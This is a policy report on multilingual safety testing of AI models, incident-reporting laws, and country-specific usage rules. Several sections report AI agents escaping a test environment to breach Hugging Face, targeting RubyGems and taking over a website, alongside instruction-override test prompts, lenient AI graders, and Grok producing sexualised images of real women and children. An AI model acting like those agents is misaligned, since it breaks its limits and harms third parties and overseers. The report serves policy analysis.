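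*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to help with dangerous requests in African languages because their answers were too badly written to be useful, not because they refused. The researchers used xAI's Grok 3 to generate scenarios for countries where people speak ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu, and native speakers checked the scenarios. This protection is accidental and may disappear as models learn to write these languages better. A company that counts only harmful answers could mistake a model's poor language skills for a working safeguard.

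The largest drop in refusals comes from much weaker evidence. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. There were only 14 requests in each language. The scoring software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The English requests were also blunter than the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of language from that of wording. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model in other languages, and none of their Gemini configurations gave unsafe responses to more than 12% of requests overall.

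Refusing too much can also harm users. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four models refused to answer ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, but refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The gap between languages in these refusals is small and seems to be closing.

### Joint tests by governments

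*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes worked together to test safeguards across languages. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

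People who knew each language judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model received which score. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. This gap is far smaller than the one Faruna found, but apart from English, these institutes tested none of the same languages.

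Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. In Swahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart within a single category. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that English isn't always the safest language.

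The institutes also compared human judgements with those of an AI grader. They disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The grader often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Companies and researchers use AI graders because people can't read millions of responses, but a grader that works in English may make a model look safer than it is in Telugu.

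The institutes tested each language only once for the main results and had few reviewers for most languages. They presented the numbers as indicative, since their main aim was to develop a common method. The exercise gave Kenya a chance to shape that method and have Swahili included.

This kind of work may have slowed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises by the network of institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the third exercise, which covered the risk of AI agents leaking data, committing fraud or carrying out cyberattacks, and added Hindi to the languages tested. The United States didn't take part in that exercise.

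### Cultural bias in nine Asian countries

Singapore's red-teaming exercise in late 2024 tested models for prejudice rather than for willingness to help with dangerous requests. In Singapore, 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part, and 308 people from seven countries joined online. The experts tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and in regional languages such as Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese. The organisers asked them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers.

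At the event in Singapore, participants submitted 2,209 responses that they thought were biased, and reviewers agreed about 1,335 of them. Reviewers confirmed 67.2% of the submissions in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards against bias are weaker outside English, except in Mandarin and Hindi.

These percentages leave out the responses that participants didn't submit, so they are not failure rates. Participants may also have found bias more easily in their own language. Still, eliciting bias took little effort, as 86.1% of the confirmed cases needed only a single prompt. Some came from questions that sounded positive, such as which Korean region has the prettiest people.

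Many of the confirmed cases were in English, so someone in Jakarta or Bangkok who writes good English can still get answers that reflect a poor understanding of their country.

Singapore has since moved on to testing whether AI apps leak data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

### When the filter needs testing too

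Mozilla.ai wrote 30 asylum scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered them, and three filters checked the answers against a safety policy. The English and Farsi versions of the policy had the same meaning, so a reliable filter should have given an answer the same score with either version.

One filter, Glider, often failed this test. When only the language of the policy changed, its score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36 to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. A filter based on GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict for 10 to 21% of answers. The third, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score by two points or more, but this may be because it was lenient about everything.

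A Farsi-speaking researcher rated all three chatbots' answers lower in Farsi than in English. FlowJudge, an automated evaluator, missed much of this difference, overrating Mistral Small's Farsi answers by an average of 1.18 points and its English answers by 0.43. Filters also made up details. One treated a user as Syrian, although the question didn't mention nationality.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the test used only 30 scenarios and one human rater. But it shows a problem that a general list of forbidden topics wouldn't solve. Advice to contact your embassy is harmless for most travellers, but could expose someone fleeing political persecution to arrest. A filter needs information about the user's situation to catch that, whether the conversation is in English or Farsi.

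Azime and colleagues found similar weaknesses in filters for African languages. Nearly half of the specialised filters they tested scored 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Guessing would score about 50%, because the dataset has roughly equal numbers of each. General-purpose models did better. The researchers then trained small filters on their own data, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The weakness seems to come largely from a lack of suitable training examples, which a developer could collect.

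### Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks

The studies above deal mostly with ordinary crime, abuse and prejudice. The Seoul commitments concern more severe risks, and public tests for these are mostly in English. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends extending tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks to other languages.

The forum wants these tests to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A tester working in Indonesian would first need to know what someone could find by searching the web in Indonesian. A model that seems to add little for an English speaker might add much more for someone who can read fewer sources. English-only tests could also underestimate a model that has learned technical knowledge from texts in other languages.

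The forum also points out that the same response might pose little risk in a country that controls access to biological materials, but give an attacker real help in one that doesn't. This is one of the clearest industry statements that a model's risk can depend on the country, which is a reason to test more carefully for countries with weak regulation.

The forum's other main recommendations are practical:

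- Write tests in the target language, with native speakers who are also experts in the risk, instead of relying on translations of English tests.
- Test the model and the finished product separately, to find out whether a failure comes from the model or from its filters.
- Check AI graders in each language before trusting them.
- Publish results by language and type of harm, not as a single average.

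No company can test fully in all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so the forum suggests tiers, with full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It recommends that tests of whether people can get around safeguards cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language.

Secrecy makes it harder to test safeguards in other languages. Test questions about weapons can be dangerous, and each translator is another person who could leak them. Export controls may also stop a company from showing the questions to experts abroad. These are good reasons to keep the questions private, but a company could still publish its overall results for each language.

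The brief is only advice, and California's law doesn't require companies to publish such results either.

### Language is not the same as country

A weakness in Portuguese safeguards affects users in both Lisbon, where the EU AI Act applies, and São Paulo, where it doesn't. A Nigerian who writes to a chatbot in English benefits from its English safety training, while someone in London who writes in Hausa may not. Differences in safeguards between languages therefore can't show whether a company treats people worse because their government didn't sign any commitments.

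Places that share a language can have different laws and customs. In the joint government exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test harmful uses no longer did so in that setting. A reviewer in Hong Kong might have judged the same responses differently.

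Few studies compare how the same product works in different countries. Most of the researchers above sent requests straight to a model or ran a downloaded copy, so they couldn't see whether a company's own app has different filters or less monitoring in some countries. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions in the same language, using the same app and account type, in cities such as Lisbon and São Paulo.

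## Who is told when an AI system causes harm abroad

When a safeguard fails and someone gets hurt, several laws require the developer to tell a public authority, usually one in the place that passed the law, even if the harm happened elsewhere. If a chatbot contributes to a death in Dhaka, its developer may have to inform officials in Brussels within ten days, but EU rules don't require it to inform anyone in Bangladesh.

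### What companies have to report, and to whom

| Rule or commitment | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents involving signatories' models with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities in the EU |
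| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Authority in the member state where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
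| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Hiroshima code | Incidents, which it does not define | None | Other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
| Seoul commitments | Nothing specific; companies will work toward sharing information | None | Not specified |
| Paris Call | Nothing specific; signatories see value in sharing information on serious incidents | None | Not specified |

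Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for developers of frontier models, but the Code does. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must send a first report within:

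- two days if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of the fundamental-rights rules.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for a report to be due. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and what the company is doing about it. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving it.

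To make reporting less daunting, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same position and has published a template for the reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, compares this position with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which notifying the regulator doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

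Companies must also track near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, a chatbot might recommend a fatal dose and a nurse might notice in time. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear in the Code but not in the Act. A company must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its models' risks are no longer acceptable, but it doesn't have to report each near miss.

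California's threshold is much higher. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people;
- a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

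An incident doesn't have to happen in California to be reportable there. But California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports only to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Foreign governments aren't on that list, though they will be able to read the office's annual summary, which combines the incidents and leaves out names. New York defines an incident similarly but gives companies less time to report it.

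Laws that require AI incidents to be reported are new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI in July 2025. China's rules may also cover someone in Kenya who uses a Chinese chatbot, but the reports would go to Chinese authorities.

The voluntary texts don't commit companies to telling a host country's government when their AI systems cause harm there. The Hiroshima code doesn't specify which government a company should tell, and the Seoul commitments have no category for incidents.

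### Whether the EU duty covers harm outside the Union

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person" without specifying where the person has to be, and the Code's deadlines have no geographic limit either. The best argument that they cover deaths abroad is that only the fundamental-rights category refers to the Union. The drafters limited that category to breaches of Union law and could have limited deaths to those in the Union in the same way.

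The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and it does not limit them to European sources. Signatories must investigate the causes of incidents to improve their risk assessments. A fatal error in Bengali is useful evidence for this wherever it occurs, because Bengali speakers in Rome may be using the same model.

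The argument against applying the reporting duty to incidents outside the Union is that the Act exists to protect people in the Union, and the AI Office supervises models on the Union market. The Code lists nine kinds of information a report must contain, and the country where the incident happened isn't one of them. A company could argue that the drafters left it out because they were thinking only of Europe, but they may equally have thought that the country didn't matter.

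In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Asking for both suggests that the Commission is also interested in incidents that didn't affect the EU. But the questions show little about whether companies have a duty to report those incidents, because the Commission can ask for more information than companies must report on their own.

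Article 73 is much more clearly territorial. It requires reports on high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to go to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. There is no such authority for an incident in Peru. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that helps market surveillance authorities spot harmful patterns. Those authorities supervise products in their own countries, so a report from Peru would be less useful to them.

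The draft covers only high-risk systems and doesn't settle the scope of Article 55. Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

Article 55 and the Code probably cover a death or serious injury outside the Union, because the wording is broad and a narrow reading would deprive the AI Office of evidence about models that Europeans use. But if a chatbot helped a Bangladeshi employer discriminate against job applicants in Dhaka, that would normally breach no Union law, so the developer would have nothing to report under the fundamental-rights category.

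### Who was told about the Hugging Face breach

The first prominent incident to fall under the EU duty happened in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident.

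Hugging Face disclosed the breach first but could not name OpenAI as the cause. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its pre-release models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

OpenAI also notified the AI Office under the AI Act. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. The statement, quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, doesn't include the dates, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

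The case is weaker evidence about harm abroad than it first appears. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York but also a large office in Paris. OpenAI may have reported the breach because of its effects in Europe, so the report may not show that the duty covers harm to an American company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers also doubt that the Act covers models that escape during testing. If they are right, OpenAI told the AI Office more than the Act required.

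OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about smaller incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

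Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI told the European Commission about another incident, in which thousands of its agents took over a German-language website in May and used it as a discussion forum. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this report to be about the website, but Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had never reported that incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report.

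The website shows how unclear the threshold is. Hennis notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and serious harm to property is hard to find. The Code has a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the Code gives the Act's definition priority. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that does no serious damage. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty even though the Hugging Face breach fell within it.

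In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, external testing and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Governments outside the EU had no right to OpenAI's report. California's law probably didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach, because no one is known to have been injured and the models escaped during a test. Hugging Face's users in India or Brazil, and their governments, had to rely on what the two companies chose to publish. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again.

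### A death in Bangladesh

Bangladesh signed neither of the Seoul declarations and is not among the governments behind the Paris Call. Suppose a man in Dhaka uses an AI developer's own app to ask its chatbot, in Bengali, how much insulin to take, follows its answer and dies on 1 March. The developer is a large Californian company that has signed the EU Code and sells the same model in Europe.

On 12 March a local newspaper reports that the family blames the chatbot. The company may not yet know that anything has happened. The Code requires it to review media reports but doesn't specify in which languages, so a company that searches only in English could miss the story.

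On 20 March an employee reads a translation, finds the conversation in the company's records and sees that the dose was wrong. The company now has good reason to suspect that its model contributed to a death. On the broader reading of the EU duty, it must send the AI Office a first report by 30 March and an update at least every four weeks after that. If it corrects the fault and reassesses the risk by 15 May, its final report is due by 14 July.

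National authorities in the EU have no obvious role, because the harm happened outside the EU. Article 73 of the EU AI Act wouldn't apply either, since a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

The company doesn't have to report the death to California, because one death from a wrong dose is neither a catastrophe under SB 53 nor a loss of control over the model. The same reasoning would apply in New York. Under the Seoul commitments, the company may choose to tell the US government, but it hasn't promised to report an incident like this to anyone.

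So nobody has to tell the government of Bangladesh. The AI Office couldn't simply forward the report, because EU law treats it as confidential. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement that protects it adequately. Without one, the health ministry in Dhaka might learn less about the case than officials in Brussels, even though its hospitals have to deal with the next patient.

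The outcome would be different if the harm were much larger, as in the earlier example of a model that helped with a nerve agent attack that killed 60 people. If that attack happened in Dhaka, the company would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the attackers still had some of the nerve agent, there would be an imminent risk of more deaths, and the 24-hour rule would apply.

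That rule requires the company to inform an appropriate authority, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The authority doesn't have to be American. In this case the police in Dhaka would be an obvious choice, though the company could probably comply by calling the FBI instead. This is the only reporting rule in the table under which a company could report directly to the authorities of a non-signatory country.

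Who learns of a harm also depends on how the person reached the model. If the man had used a health app that a Dhaka firm built on the developer's API, the firm would probably hear of his death first, and the developer might depend on the firm to tell it. If the firm had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer would have no record of the conversation and might never find out what the model had answered.

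The victim's family could start the process themselves. Signatories must tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the AI Office. A relative or a doctor in Dhaka could therefore write to the developer, which could hardly deny knowing about the incident once it had read the letter. But few people in Bangladesh are likely to know that a European code gives them this option.

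### Tumbler Ridge and the police in Canada

Canada signed both Seoul declarations in 2024. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. She had used ChatGPT, and people now suing OpenAI accuse it of failing to warn the police about her.

OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. Staff considered contacting the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't show the imminent and credible risk of serious harm that its policy then required. It contacted Canadian police after the shooting.

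Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in the Northern District of California. New plaintiffs, including teachers and students who were at the school, filed another 30 in September, according to Chiang (2026) in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims, which also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

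British Columbia's own lawsuit brings the total to 38. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced on 21 September that it was suing OpenAI in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). Earlier that month, the premier, David Eby, had blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

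Canada's signing of the Seoul declarations did not affect whether OpenAI had to call the police, because the declarations put no duties on companies. Canada also had no law of its own that required AI developers to report dangerous users, so it was in the same position as Bangladesh on this point.

Even a law like the EU's or California's wouldn't have required a warning. Incident reporting begins after someone is harmed, whereas the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have acted months earlier. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had ten days to report a suspected link to the deaths to regulators in Brussels, not to the police in British Columbia. California's 24-hour rule covers imminent danger, but it applies only after a critical safety incident, and a user's violent conversations don't count as one.

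The lawsuits may show whether American courts will recognise a duty to warn. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists can have a duty to protect someone whom a patient has threatened. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, whereas OpenAI has around a billion users and knows them mostly through their messages. But OpenAI's staff had read this user's conversations and thought them serious enough to ban her. If the courts did recognise such a duty, there is no obvious reason it would cover only victims in the United States.

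After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria for referring users to the police, and promised a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement and better detection of banned users who return. These changes came after ministers had summoned the company to Ottawa, so they seem to result more from public pressure than from anything Canada had signed. The looser criteria could also help in other countries, while the direct contact helps only Canada.

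In September OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, Euractiv reported. It covers models that take unexpected actions, as in the Hugging Face breach, but not users who may be planning violence.

### The case for telling the country where the harm happened

Under the international rules on air accidents, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation and notifies the countries where it was registered, designed and built. Bangladesh would normally lead the inquiry into a crash in Dhaka, even if the aircraft was built in the United States. But when a chatbot contributes to a death in Bangladesh, the developer holds most of the evidence and Bangladesh has no agreed role in the inquiry.

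A health ministry that received an early report could warn hospitals, look for similar cases and ask for a correction in the local language. The AI Office is poorly placed to do any of this in Bangladesh and has no mandate to do so.

Requiring companies to report incidents to every government has drawbacks. An incident report may contain what a user typed, and some governments would use that to find critics or punish people who had asked about abortion or homosexuality. A duty to warn the police would put users at greater risk, because a company would have to identify the user for the warning to be useful. Many countries also have no office that could receive the reports, and early reports are often wrong.

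These objections are strong against handing over conversations or names, but much weaker against a short notice that a product gave dangerous advice on insulin in Bengali. A ministry could act on that notice without knowing who had asked. Companies could send such notices to health or consumer-safety agencies, or publish them. The European Commission says it wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work on a common framework for AI incidents. A common format could make notices from different places easier to compare, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to send them.

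A host country could, without waiting for an agreement, set up one address where doctors and families report harm from AI products, and forward credible cases to the developer and the AI Office. A company that has signed the Code would find it hard to ignore a health ministry's letter about a death, and the letter would probably start the ten-day reporting period.

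## Usage rules and safeguards that change from country to country

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each publish one usage policy for customers in every country they serve. Their products vary more between countries than their rules do. A developer can refuse to serve a country, give a government special terms, or geoblock a feature (switch it off for users in chosen countries).

### One policy under many legal systems

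OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all the company's products and set no separate rules for any country. They ban real-money gambling, for example, so a betting firm in Nairobi can't take bets through OpenAI's models, even though Kenya licenses betting.

Local law still affects what some of these rules prohibit. OpenAI doesn't let customers offer tools that give tailored advice "that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved. Each country decides which advice needs a license, so the same rule may restrict a debt-advice app in the UK but not in Peru.

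Anthropic's *Usage Policy* refers to local law more directly, requiring customers to obey the laws "in your jurisdiction". In medicine, law, credit and other high-risk areas, a qualified person must also review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. If local law conflicts with these requirements or adds to them, customers should follow local law. But Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child, whatever the age of majority in the user's country.

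Rules like these can help most in countries that have no AI law. If a firm in Dhaka builds a health app on Claude that recommends insulin doses, it must have a qualified person check each dose, just as a firm in Germany must. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its model, but it cannot see whether a qualified person checks the answers. In practice, the firm's customers depend on its honesty or on checks by a local regulator.

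A duty to obey local law can also include laws that restrict speech. Thailand punishes insults to the king, so a Thai citizen who uses Claude to write a leaflet against him could break Anthropic's rules as well as Thai law. Yet Anthropic also forbids customers from using its products to find content to censor on a government's behalf.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans sexually explicit content and deception, among other things. Google may make exceptions based on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, not on where the user lives. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to "anyone using our Service" and requires lawful use. Meta and DeepSeek also tell users not to break local law, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's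 content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust.

### Excluded countries and government customers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in places it doesn't serve. The rule applies to these companies "regardless of where they operate", according to the statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't use Claude, but an independent firm there can. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's reason was national security. The governments of such countries can compel companies to share data and work with their intelligence agencies.

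Excluding a country keeps its people from using the product, but it doesn't protect them from what others do with it. Exclusion also encourages people there to use other models. Free Malaysia Today says the absence of ChatGPT helped Chinese models grow. Many of those models come from developers that have signed none of the voluntary commitments.

Government customers can sometimes get exceptions. OpenAI must review and approve any use of its products for national security, intelligence or policing before it begins. It can also waive other restrictions case by case, but each waiver covers only the approved partner and use. Even approved customers may not use the products for mass domestic surveillance, though the word "domestic" means this ban does not clearly stop a government from watching another country's population.

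Anthropic may agree to contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the safeguards adequate. Neither company limits these exceptions to the US government. But each company decides whether to grant one, so a Kenyan ministry has no right to the terms that a US department gets.

Meta has openly based exceptions to its usage rules on alliances. Its policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, bans military use, but in November 2024 Meta allowed American defence and national-security agencies to use the models. It later extended this exception to several allied countries, including France, Japan and South Korea.

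### When a company keeps one standard everywhere

A strict law in one large market can change products in countries that have no such law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because it often starts with EU rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU AI Act when it was still a proposal. It distinguished a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules in products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy the rules.

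The de facto form depends on two business decisions. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of following the rule. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the same version elsewhere or maintain a separate one.

Suppose a developer earns €300 million a year in the EU and a new rule would cost it €40 million a year. The developer would stay in the EU. Customers elsewhere would prefer a version without the EU's changes, and selling them one would bring in another €10 million a year. The developer would still sell the European version everywhere if a separate one cost €60 million a year to build and maintain, but it would sell both versions if the separate one cost only €1 million a year.

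Siegmann and Anderljung discuss several conditions that make a single version more likely:

- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules, and the EU has the expertise to write and enforce them well.
- Customers keep buying when a product becomes somewhat more expensive or less capable.
- Separate versions are expensive, especially if developers have to separate them early and then maintain both.

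Given these conditions, they expected the effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also thought it might reach the general-purpose models that other companies build on, because developers would want those companies' products to meet EU requirements by default. By contrast, they expected much of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers content moderation on large platforms, to have little effect abroad because the cost of running different versions would be low enough for platforms to do so.

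### Retraining a model or changing a filter

Training a frontier model from scratch for one country would be extremely expensive. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data or teaches the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, the change applies in every country that gets the model. But the developer can switch a filter on in France and off in Peru without changing the model, and it can adjust features or licences for each country just as easily.

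Measures against catastrophic risks should therefore vary less from country to country than everyday product safeguards. Developers also have little to gain from loosening them, because few paying customers want help with a biological weapon, whereas many would pay for a product with looser rules on adult entertainment.

This prediction has limits because developers also use filters and account monitoring against catastrophic risks, and those are as easy to vary by country as a nudity filter. A developer could also afford a national version of a model with different refusals, because fine-tuning, a short round of further training, costs far less than training from scratch. The main remaining cost would be testing that version.

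Events since 2022 support part of the argument. OpenAI forbids customers in every country from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also forbids predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile. Both rules closely follow bans in the EU AI Act. Anthropic bans sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs or sexual orientation, a list almost the same as the Act's.

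The timing also suggests that the EU's AI Act prompted the change. OpenAI's changelog records an update on 29 January 2025 "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before the Act's bans took effect. This doesn't prove that the Act was the cause, but such specific wording is hard to explain otherwise. Siegmann and Anderljung had given the bans only a small chance of influencing products outside the EU.

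These contract terms partly fill the gap in the Act that lets European companies export banned systems. The Act may allow a firm in Lyon to sell emotion-recognition software to employers in Brazil, but the firm can't build that software on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaking its contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep their rules uniform across countries because they would earn little from allowing the banned uses elsewhere, and because a single policy is simpler to explain and enforce. The cost of separate versions doesn't explain the uniformity, since a lawyer could easily write different rules for each country.

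Companies have also limited some safeguards to certain countries while offering others worldwide. After Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month. When it restored access, it introduced an age check in Italy and a form that people in the EU could use to object to the use of their data. In the same week, it let users worldwide turn off their chat history. X, the social network integrated with Grok, has a UK version of its enforcement rules. In that version, X added seven references to content harmful to children, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*.

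Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos fit the prediction less well. They addressed a severe cybersecurity risk, yet for a time they depended on whether an organisation was American. Access lists are easy to change, and the home government had a strong interest in the result.

### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest case of a company varying a safeguard by country began in late December 2025. Users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

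Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection.

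The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced just over three million sexualised images, a higher figure that also included images of men and children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total. The two estimates cover different images, and the group's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

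xAI already had a rule against this. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that the images of minors apparently broke the company's own ban on sexualising children. The rule was the same in every country, and it failed because the product didn't enforce it.

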